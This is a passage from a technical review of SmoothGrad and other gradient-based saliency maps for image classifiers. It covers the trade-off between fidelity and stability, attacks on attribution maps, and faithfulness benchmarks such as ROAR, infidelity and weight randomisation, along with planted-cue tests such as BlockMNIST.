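Here m is the number of input values, and Λ again depends on the weight matrices. The limit doubles if the noise doubles or if the number of input values quadruples. Ye and Farnia write that the error itself grows in proportion to σ, but they prove this only for the limit. A linear network has zero fidelity error at every noise level.

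The proof also assumes that the slope of the activation function changes gradually, which excludes the ReLU. In the earlier network with a seam at $x_2 = 3$, the raw derivative with respect to $x_2$ is −3 at (2, 2.999). With σ = 0.01, about 46% of the noisy copies land beyond the seam, and the average derivative is −1.2. Closer to the seam, even less noise causes the same change, so no fixed multiple of σ can bound the change. ResNets use ReLUs, so the evidence for the trade-off in ResNets comes from the experiments.

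### Debugging a network or discovering a pattern

Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ according to the purpose of the map. For debugging a misclassification, they advise putting fidelity first and using little noise. The error may come from a quirk that the particular network picked up from its training sample, and smoothing might remove that quirk from the map.

A researcher may instead want to use the network to learn about the world. Ye and Farnia cite work by Mitani and colleagues, who used such maps to find the region of a retinal photograph that is related to anaemia. A region highlighted for one network but not for another trained on different patients is a poor candidate for a medical discovery, so stability matters more here and stronger smoothing may be worthwhile. Ye and Farnia do not give a noise level for either purpose. In their ImageNet experiments, similarity and overlap improved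 most at a suitable σ, so more noise is not always better, even for discovery.

The distinction is sensible, but stability is necessary but not sufficient for a discovery. If nearly all the boats in a dataset are floating, a network trained on either half of the data will learn to rely on water, and the two maps will agree. Averaging the maps of many separately trained networks, as Woerl and colleagues proposed, is a more direct way to remove the chance effects of training. Ye and Farnia object that this requires much more computation.

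### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues look at the loss of fidelity within a single network. They regard a heatmap method as replacing the network's function f with a surrogate $\tilde f$ and showing the gradient of the surrogate. For SmoothGrad, the surrogate is the smoothed function. The explanation gap is the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int_{\mathcal{X}} \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\rVert^2\,dx$$

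The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For many other methods nobody can write down the surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the absolute difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the raw map as a stand-in for the gap. Expected frequency is their measure of fine detail, such as speckle. The table gives averages over 1,000 images for two small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLUs and one with a smoother activation function.

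| Method | Frequency, ReLU network | Gap, ReLU network | Frequency, smoother network | Gap, smoother network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
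| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.394 | 0.005 | undefined | undefined |

SmoothGrad had the largest gap in the ReLU network. It changed much less in larger networks trained on ImageNet, with a gap of 0.017 for a ResNet-50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer.

The stand-in makes the trade-off partly arithmetic. Whenever a method lowers the expected frequency, its gap equals the reduction, so its expected frequency and its gap always add up to the frequency of the raw map. For SmoothGrad, 0.286 + 0.104 = 0.390. Any method that produces a smoother map of the same network will have a matching gap, no matter how well it describes the network.

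A small gap is also weak evidence that two maps are alike. The measure ignores shifts and rotations, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, so moving all the brightness from a dog to the grass beside it could leave the gap at zero. Integrated gradients has a gap of only 0.007 in the ReLU network, even though it measures contribution and the raw gradient measures sensitivity. The integral in the original definition would detect both differences.

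The raw map of the smoother network has less fine detail than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network (0.202 against 0.286), and it has no gap. SmoothGrad therefore has little fine detail left to remove from the smoother network's map. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that changing the network can give smoother explanations without compromising faithfulness. But as with other remedies that involve retraining, the cleaner map describes the new network, not the one it replaced.

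### Attacks that change only the map

Stability also matters when the network stays the same and the photograph changes slightly. In the 2019 attacks mentioned earlier, Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. changed the map but not the prediction. Such an attack, which *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes in more detail, works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a goal, such as a map that resembles some other picture.
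2. A program computes how the map would change with each pixel. This requires second derivatives, which are zero inside every linear piece of a ReLU network, so the attacker temporarily replaces the ReLUs with a smooth approximation.
3. The program adjusts the pixels in small steps towards the goal, within a limit on the total change. Dombrowski and colleagues' version also penalises changes in the network's outputs, so that the scores stay similar as well as the predicted class.

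In a fixed ReLU network, the resulting change in the raw gradient map is limited, because the network has a finite number of linear pieces and therefore a largest possible gradient. Sarpong and Commey are wrong about this case when they write that the change can be made arbitrarily large. But it can be large enough to make the map useless to a viewer. They describe SmoothGrad as an approximate remedy.

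The seam at $x_2 = 3$ shows why averaging helps. Moving from (2, 2.999) to (2, 3.001) changes the score by 0.002 and the raw derivative by 4. With σ = 0.1, the averaged derivative goes from −1.02 to −0.98, a change of only about 0.03. Agarwal and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind:

$$\lVert \nabla f_\sigma(x') - \nabla f_\sigma(x)\rVert \;\le\; \frac{M}{2\sigma}\,\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

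M is the largest size the raw gradient reaches at any input. More noise gives a stronger guarantee, and the formula does not include the number of input values.

The 2 in the denominator seems to be a mistake. For $f(x) = |x|$, the raw derivative never exceeds 1 in size. With σ = 1, the averaged derivative rises from −0.08 at x = −0.1 to 0.08 at x = 0.1, a change of 0.16, but the formula allows at most 0.10. (Rounding off the corner slightly makes no real difference.) Ye and Farnia prove the inequality with M/σ instead, which allows 0.20.

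Even the corrected guarantee covers only very small changes to a photograph. An attack that changes each of 120,000 input values by one brightness step, 1/255, moves the image a distance of 1.36. With σ = 0.15, the formula then allows the map to change by about 9M, but two averaged gradients can never differ by more than 2M. The guarantee is useful only when the average change per input value is less than about a quarter of a brightness step. SmoothGrad may resist stronger attacks in practice, but this theorem does not show it.

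Agarwal and colleagues tested robustness on their small tabular networks. For each test example, they drew ten random neighbours, at a typical distance of 0.1 per feature, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. With σ = 1, this change approached zero as the number of copies grew, levelling off at about 200 copies. With few copies, smaller σ gave more robust explanations, the opposite of what one would expect from the formula. Sampling error probably explains this, because gradients vary more among widely scattered copies. Because the neighbours were random, the experiment does not show how robust SmoothGrad is to an attacker who searches for the neighbour that changes the explanation most. It also did not compare SmoothGrad with the raw gradient.

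The guarantee also assumes that the network wasn't built to mislead explanation methods. Slack et al., whose work Sarpong and Commey review, built models that discriminate on real data but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocent. This works because both methods query the model on artificial inputs, where it behaves differently. SmoothGrad also relies on inputs that look unlike real photographs, so a dishonest developer could in principle try the same trick.

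### A constant map is perfectly stable

A method that returns the same uniform grey map for every photograph and every network is perfectly stable but useless, like the bright disc described earlier. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) show formally that if the only goal is to minimize sensitivity to small changes in the input, the best answer is a "vacuous constant explanation".

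As σ increases, SmoothGrad approaches a map that is the same for every input. In the network with one ReLU unit, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, both raw derivatives are 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at (3, 3). With σ = 100, their averages are 0.50 at (0, 0) and 0.49 at (3, 3), because the noise is much larger than the difference between the two inputs.

Ye and Farnia's stability bound goes to zero as σ grows, but part of this gain in stability comes from the whole map fading towards zero. Their theorem assumes that the network's input is bounded, which also bounds the class score. By Stein's lemma, the averaged gradient of a bounded function shrinks at least as fast as 1/σ.

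Stability can also be a fault at ordinary settings. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compared maps for ImageNet photographs with maps for altered versions that fooled the classifier VGG16. Each map explained the class that VGG16 predicted for that image. For every method tested except the paper's own variant of guided backpropagation, the two maps looked the same even though the predicted class had changed. The map for the altered image still showed the object, but it didn't help explain the mistake.

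### Is distance from the raw gradient a loss?

Ye and Farnia define fidelity in a footnote as faithfulness to the original map, but later call that map the "ground-truth map". Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise assign the raw gradient a gap of zero and call the gap a measure of faithfulness. In both papers, the raw gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, so moving away from it is a loss only if it was the right description to begin with.

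Agarwal and colleagues argue the opposite, that if derivatives fluctuate sharply at small scales, the gradient at one point is less meaningful than the average over nearby points. The rippled line $x + 0.01\sin(300x)$ shows when each side is right. The table compares its actual changes, starting at x = 0.5, with the changes predicted from the raw derivative of 3.10 and from the averaged derivative of 1.02.

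| Increase in x | Actual change | Predicted from the raw derivative | Predicted from the average (σ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0034 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.310 | 0.102 |

The average predicts the effect of the larger step much better than the raw derivative does, though the raw derivative is better for the tiny step. Few people reading a heatmap want to know the effect of making a pixel 0.001 brighter, so the case for the average is strong. The averaged derivatives are also the weights of the linear function that best fits the scores of the noisy copies.

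SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the photograph with random noise added, so its map may still be a poor guide to how the network responds to natural changes, such as a dog turning its head. Averaging makes the map depend less on the exact photograph, but it also makes the map depend on σ, the noise level the user chooses. *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) found that many attribution methods are highly sensitive to such settings, and that even a new random seed can give a different explanation.

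Theoretical results support both a loss and a gain in faithfulness from smoothing. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove for SmoothGrad that an explanation can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They also prove that a robust network has robust explanations without smoothing, but their argument for the trade-off applies to any model. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites a proof that smoothing improves faithfulness under certain assumptions.

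The two results are compatible if a little smoothing improves a map but a lot makes it worse. Yeh and colleagues observed this pattern on MNIST digits when they measured infidelity, the error in using a map to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. As they raised the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, while the map's sensitivity to small input changes kept falling.

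## Do smoothed maps score better in tests of faithfulness?

Smoothed maps do better than raw ones in some tests of faithfulness and worse in others. Researchers have no correct heatmap to compare against, so they test for properties that a faithful map should have. Some remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the classification worsens. Others use the map to predict how the output will respond to a change in the input, or scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes.

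### Removing pixels and training again

A photograph with missing pixels looks unlike anything the network saw in training, so accuracy may drop because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels were important. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to rule this out by training new networks on the altered images. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

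1. Train a ResNet-50 on a collection of photographs and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map. Hooker and colleagues averaged five training runs for each ranking and removal level. They used a random ranking and an edge filter as controls, since neither depends on the network. They tested on ImageNet, Birdsnap (47,386 training photographs of birds) and Food-101 (75,750 of dishes). The table shows the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

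| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Raw gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

The raw gradient did worse than random removal, and SmoothGrad did worse still. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on either collection. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the derivatives, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. On ImageNet, accuracy was 63.53% after random removal, 66.75% with the raw gradient, 11.09% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% with VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient-times-input, but integrated gradients, a closely related method, also did worse than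 random on all three collections.

### Why squaring made such a difference

SmoothGrad's poor result has a lot to do with how Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels. They used signed values, so pixels with strongly negative derivatives came last. In a companion experiment, they kept the highest-ranked pixels and replaced the rest. On Birdsnap, a network trained on only the top 10% of SmoothGrad's ranking reached 64.64% accuracy. A network trained on only the bottom 10%, with the top 90% removed, reached 65.02%, and one trained on a random 10% reached about 38%.

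Both ends of SmoothGrad's ranking therefore contained much more information than a random sample, as one would expect if the strongly positive and strongly negative derivatives both lay on the bird. SmoothGrad may have highlighted the bird, while the signed ranking left part of it in the image. The raw gradient shows the same pattern more weakly, with 57.51% for the top tenth and 56.08% for the bottom tenth.

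Signs explain only part of the gain, and the rest came from averaging the squares. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a single raw gradient, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, did only slightly better than random removal. A single gradient is speckled, so removing its brightest pixels probably leaves neighbours of nearly the same colour, from which a new network can still recognise the object. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for this to later research, but they noted that the two methods behave alike because the average derivative is usually small compared with its fluctuations, and without it the two formulas are the same.

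ROAR's published accuracies do not include a test that ranks pixels by the absolute value of SmoothGrad's averages, although people usually display SmoothGrad that way. The SmoothGrad maps it tested also averaged only 15 noisy copies, while Smilkov and colleagues saw the maps improve up to about 50. ROAR is therefore stronger evidence against ranking pixels by signed SmoothGrad values than against the usual absolute-value maps.

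### A retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably also informative to the original network. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

The second possibility can make a correct map look bad. If a network recognises dogs by their ears alone, a correct map marks only the ears. But a new network trained on images with the ears removed can use the tails instead, so accuracy hardly drops. A map that marked the whole dog would score better, though it would describe the original network less accurately.

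Retraining measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which can differ from what a particular network used. The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining also show this difference. Each example had 16 features, four of which carried a weak signal about the label. All 16 also contained shared interference, typically about ten times as strong as the signal. To test the worst possible ranking, Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 features without the signal first. The accuracy of their linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until they began to remove the four informative features. They concluded that retraining had correctly exposed a bad ranking. But a linear model fitted to such data uses the 12 features to subtract the interference, so this model did rely on them.

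Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map traces a bird exactly, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a bird-shaped patch of uniform colour. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leaked information strongly affects the results of pixel-removal tests.

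Blurry maps also have an advantage in ROAR. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the network or the data. The data processing inequality implies that this cannot add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They trace the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks, which they found on three image collections. This fits an earlier result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where a new method came slightly behind the best two in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

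SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore score better partly because they remove broad regions. Neither control in the original study can be used to test this, because random pixels are scattered and an edge filter marks thin lines. A useful third control would have been to use a blurry disc in the middle of every photograph as the heatmap.

### Removing pixels without retraining

Without retraining, a removal test examines the network that the heatmap explains, but on a kind of image the network was not trained on. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A retrained network reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

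Researchers try to limit the problem by choosing less disruptive replacements. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-ranked small patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with patches from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. They then measured how far the prediction fell in three classifiers. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly outperformed the raw gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. The comparison did not include SmoothGrad.

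Which methods score best depends on the number and order of the replaced pixels and on the network, as well as on the blurring. In Hesse and colleagues' test, which also used blurred pixels, gradient-times-input scored clearly better than the raw gradient on a network without biases.

*DAVE* (2026) proposes a method for vision transformers and compares it with SmoothGrad, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and three methods made for transformers. Its deletion test removes pixels from ImageNet photographs and gives the best score to the method with the flattest curve, meaning that the prediction weakens least. DAVE's method had the flattest curve, so it beat both SmoothGrad and gradient-times-input on this test. People who propose a method usually also choose the test, which is a reason to wait for independent comparisons.

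The replacement value alone can change the ranking of the methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine replacement values on a residual network and a vision transformer, using 6,000 explanations for the transformer. Deletion depended too much on the replacement value to be reliable on either network. Insertion, which adds pixels in order of importance, was more stable, though less so on the transformer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that the result also depends on the size of the removed patches and on whether researchers track the predicted class or the correct one.

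Rong and colleagues' ROAD test reduces the information leaked by the shape of the removed region and needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. It also makes different removal tests agree more often. But Song and colleagues found that ROAD is also biased towards blurry maps, so a smoothed map could still gain an unfair advantage.

Researchers can also optimise a map for the test itself. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows that such a map can reach a leading insertion score even though the network gets the right answer on the partly filled images through internal steps that the original photograph does not support.

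### Predicting the response to a change

The best evidence that averaging can make a map more faithful comes from infidelity, the measure introduced by Yeh and colleagues. It treats a map as a set of slopes and checks how well they predict the effect of changing the input. If I is the change subtracted from the input x, and Φ is the map, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\Phi - \bigl(f(x) - f(x-I)\bigr)\right)^2\right]$$

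The first term inside the brackets is the predicted fall in the output, and the rest is the actual fall. The user chooses the distribution of changes to average over. A lower value is better.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the effect of smoothing with a function of two inputs whose gradient keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the gradient predicts no change in output when only the second input changes. But raising the second input to 15.9 raises the output to 18. The average gradient over a wide neighbourhood is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 2. The squared error of the prediction is therefore 4 for the raw gradient and about 0 for the average.

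### When smoothing lowers infidelity

Which map scores best depends on how the user chooses to change the input in the test. Yeh and colleagues prove that the raw gradient is best for tiny changes to one input value at a time. When the changes set one feature to zero, multiplying the best map by the input gives the exact effect of occluding each feature.

If the changes are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best map is SmoothGrad with the same σ and unlimited copies. To see this, set the derivative of the infidelity with respect to Φ to zero:

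$$\sigma^2\,\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[I\,\bigl(f(x) - f(x-I)\bigr)\right]$$

The term with f(x) vanishes because the noise averages to zero. With ε = −I, the rest becomes $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]$, which by Stein's lemma equals σ² times the gradient of the smoothed function. So no other map with one slope per input value can predict the effects of such noise better. This shows what SmoothGrad is good at, though the result is a little circular because the test uses the same noise as the method.

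For other kinds of change, Yeh and colleagues prove a limit on the infidelity of a smoothed map. It involves two numbers:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_{\text{smooth}}, x) \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average INFD of the unsmoothed maps around } x$$

$C_1$ is small if the network responds to the change so similarly at neighbouring inputs that the differences are much smaller than the raw maps' errors there. $C_2$ is small if these errors have different signs and cancel in the average. If the fraction is below 1, the smoothed map is certain to score better than the average raw map nearby. With $C_1 = 0.04$, for example, $C_2$ must be below 0.6.

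The paper states the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below 0.25. Above that, the formula would require a negative infidelity, which is impossible. Both conditions are plausible when the gradient fluctuates rapidly around a steady trend, but they fail if the gradients at neighbouring inputs are wrong in the same direction, because averaging cannot cancel a shared error.

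### How much infidelity fell in practice

Yeh and colleagues smoothed maps by averaging those of 200 copies of the image, each with uniform instead of Gaussian noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. They tested the raw gradient by replacing the whole image with a noisy baseline, and gradient-times-input by removing random squares. The last column gives the infidelity of a map computed to minimise infidelity.

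| Map | Images | Unsmoothed | Smoothed | Optimised map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | MNIST | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.51 |
| Gradient-times-input | MNIST | 2.38 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| Gradient-times-input | CIFAR-10 | 15.99 | 13.94 | 2.27 |
| Gradient-times-input | ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Smoothing more than halved the infidelity of the raw gradient on handwritten digits. The improvement for gradient-times-input was smaller, and on ImageNet it was negligible. Since each figure is an average over only 50 images, a difference of 0.01 could be due to chance. The optimised maps were far better in every case, so fluctuating gradients account for only part of the error. However, the optimised maps had an advantage because they were fitted to the kind of change used in the test.

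A small experiment with people also gives reason for caution. Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen participants tried to tell from the maps which half each network used. Smoothing lowered the gradient map's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Each method received 32 answers, so the difference was one answer. With the optimised map, participants were right 88% of the time.

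Gradient-based maps can also have worse infidelity than a map with no information. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested three other gradient-based methods on a detector of AI-generated images. Integrated gradients had an infidelity of 3.31, and two versions of Grad-CAM had 2.14 and 1.22. Constant maps, which give every pixel the same value, had about 1.1 to 1.2. This may be partly because of the overall size of the values, since a map with the right pattern but values ten times too large makes very large errors. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem by first rescaling every map to the size that gave it the lowest infidelity.

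### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network's weights do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tests this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. After each step, it compares the new map with the original. Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 on photographs and smaller networks on MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST.

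The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps both changed substantially, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing the test. It also notes that the SmoothGrad map came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than static. This can happen because even an untrained convolutional network responds differently at edges. In uniform areas, neighbouring units switch on or off together, whereas an edge produces a distinct pattern of active units and so a different gradient.

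The gradient-times-input maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights. The rank correlation of the signed values with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed high. This is because the method multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.9 and 0.1, and random weights give them derivatives of similar size. The product for the first pixel will be about nine times as large, with a random sign. Taking absolute values removes the sign and leaves a noisy copy of the photograph.

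Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. For images of digits, gradient-times-input maps still showed the digit clearly, because multiplying by the input leaves the black background blank. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same for a digit 3.

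Later experiments support the view that the multiplication is responsible. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) removed the input multiplier from integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, and from several related methods. Without it, all the methods that used ordinary backpropagation responded to random weights.

### Noise passes the test

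The main weakness of the weight randomisation test is that a useless map can pass it. A method that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would produce unrelated maps before and after randomisation, which is the best possible result. Binder and colleagues prove this for structural similarity, one of the measures in the original study. Structural similarity includes the covariance of the two maps, which is close to zero for unrelated noise.

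Tests that randomize a network's weights favor noisy maps, so raw gradients, which tend to be noisy, benefit. Binder and colleagues expect gradient-times-input to benefit too, and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. If SmoothGrad changes less than the raw gradient when the weights are randomized, it may just be less noisy, which would not make it less faithful.

Randomising weights should not change a faithful map completely, because it leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, since skip connections carried much of the signal around that layer. Even without skip connections, strongly active regions tend to keep their influence. Suppose one unit's output is ten times another's and both receive new random weights. If the stronger unit's contribution is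 positive, the weaker unit's contribution is larger only about 3% of the time. A map that still highlights the strongly active region is therefore correct.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The raw gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks, although guided backpropagation had failed the original test. Binder and colleagues recommend using weight randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank methods that pass. This seems right, because passing is only weak evidence in a map's favour, although failing is a reason to distrust it, at least if the test keeps the signs.

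### Why the tests disagree

The tests use different definitions of "relied on", so a map can pass one and fail another without contradiction. The network $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1) shows how much a map's score can depend on the definition. The table gives the squared error of each map's prediction for three changes to the input.

| Change | Actual fall in the output | Raw gradient (0, 0) | SmoothGrad, σ = 1 (0.24, 0.24) | Average slopes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), as in integrated gradients (0.5, 0.5) |
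|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one input by 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.000006 | 0.000025 |
| Set one input to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Set both inputs to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |

The raw gradient is perfect for the first two changes and the worst of the three methods for the last. SmoothGrad has the lowest average error when the changes are Gaussian noise with σ = 1, though it is not the best in any row. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this dependence on the choice of changes explicit by including their distribution in its definition of faithfulness, which has infidelity as one case.

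ROAR would give yet another result for the same example. If either input is enough to determine the label, a retrained network can use whichever one remains, so accuracy would not fall until both were removed. Sarpong and Commey note that published evaluations have led to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, even on the same benchmarks.

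## Do these maps reveal features a model is known to use?

Raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps often highlight a feature that a model really uses, provided the feature is a visible mark and the user already suspects it. They are much less reliable for finding a feature that nobody suspects, and they can also highlight parts of an image that had no bearing on the answer. The evidence comes from planted-feature tests, in which researchers make a model depend on a cue of their choice and so know what a correct map should show. A typical test has three steps:

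1. Add a cue, such as a small printed tag, to the training images of one class.
2. Train the model, then add the tag to images from other classes and count how often the answer switches to the tagged class. If it usually does, the model relies on the tag.
3. Compute maps for images with the tag and check whether they highlight it.

A method that finds a planted cue may still miss natural ones. A planted tag is compact, looks the same every time and predicts the class perfectly, while a natural cue may be weak or spread over the whole image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of X-ray scanner, a cue with no single location for a map to mark. Researchers can rarely test such cases directly because verified labels for spurious cues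 are seldom available at scale (*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, 2025). Failure on a planted cue is more informative than success, since a method that misses an obvious tag is unlikely to find a subtle cue.

### A digit and an empty block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, created an image dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a square with diagonals, which is unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in a random half of the images.

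An 18-layer residual network and a simpler fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so the digit must have determined the answers. Yet the raw gradient maps of both networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They propose that a map highlights where informative features appear in other images, as well as where one appears in the image being explained. To test this, they made a version of the collection with the digit always on top. The maps of networks trained on these images highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. When they moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, so these networks had learned to detect digits only at the top.

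Leakage cannot explain the bright random patch in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, because that corner never contained anything informative.

### How a correct gradient can mark the wrong place

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each example has ten input values. One of the first five is +1 or −1, its sign is the class, and the other nine values are 0. The following function classifies every example correctly:

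$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

Its derivative is 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the last five. If the signal is at $x_3$, the raw gradient map marks all five positions equally. The derivatives are correct, since a signal at $x_1$ would have changed the score too. But the map will mislead viewers about four of the five positions if they want to know what produced this answer.

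This function is linear, so its map is the same for every example. The map of a network with a hidden layer could mark only the position that holds the signal, but Shah and colleagues prove that it need not. They show that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs has an optimal solution whose gradient is the same size at every position where a signal can occur and zero elsewhere. "Optimal" here means that the solution separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and training tends towards solutions of this kind. The theorem does not show that every trained network reaches such a solution, but the networks that Shah and colleagues trained with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern.

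SmoothGrad does not help in this example, because the average of a constant gradient is the same gradient. On BlockMNIST, SmoothGrad maps also highlighted the null block at all three noise levels tested (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). Gradient-times-input would give the right answer in the simplified example, because the four empty positions have the value 0. It would not have that advantage on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains a drawing. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient-times-input on BlockMNIST, but integrated gradients also highlighted the null block.

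Occlusion, which measures the actual change in the output, did too. This suggests that the null block had some influence on the class score, even though it almost never changed the predicted class. The ground truth for judging the maps is therefore slightly less clear-cut than it appears.

### What adversarial training changes

The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues leave open exactly how the training achieves this on BlockMNIST, but the simplified data suggest an answer. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.35. If the signal is +1, lowering all five relevant inputs by 0.35 reduces their sum from 1 to −0.75, and the function above gives the wrong class. A function that ignores small values resists the attack:

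$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[\max(0,\, x_i - 0.35) - \max(0,\, -x_i - 0.35)\right]$$

After the attack, the signal is 0.65 and contributes 0.30, while the other four inputs are −0.35 and contribute nothing, so the predicted class is still correct. On the original example, the derivative of g is 1 at the signal and 0 at the other inputs, so the map no longer leaks. The maps of networks that Shah and colleagues trained against attacks of this size also marked only the signal.

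The two functions classify all the original examples identically but respond differently to changes, so the better map again belongs to a different network. Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed pixels from photographs. When they kept fewer than about 40% of the pixels, those with the largest gradients were less informative to ordinary residual networks than those with the smallest. Adversarial training reversed this order.

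### Confirming a suspected cue

Adebayo and colleagues modelled their tests on an engineer who receives a finished medical classifier. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case they tied one class to a planted cue: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if no cue moved more than 10%.

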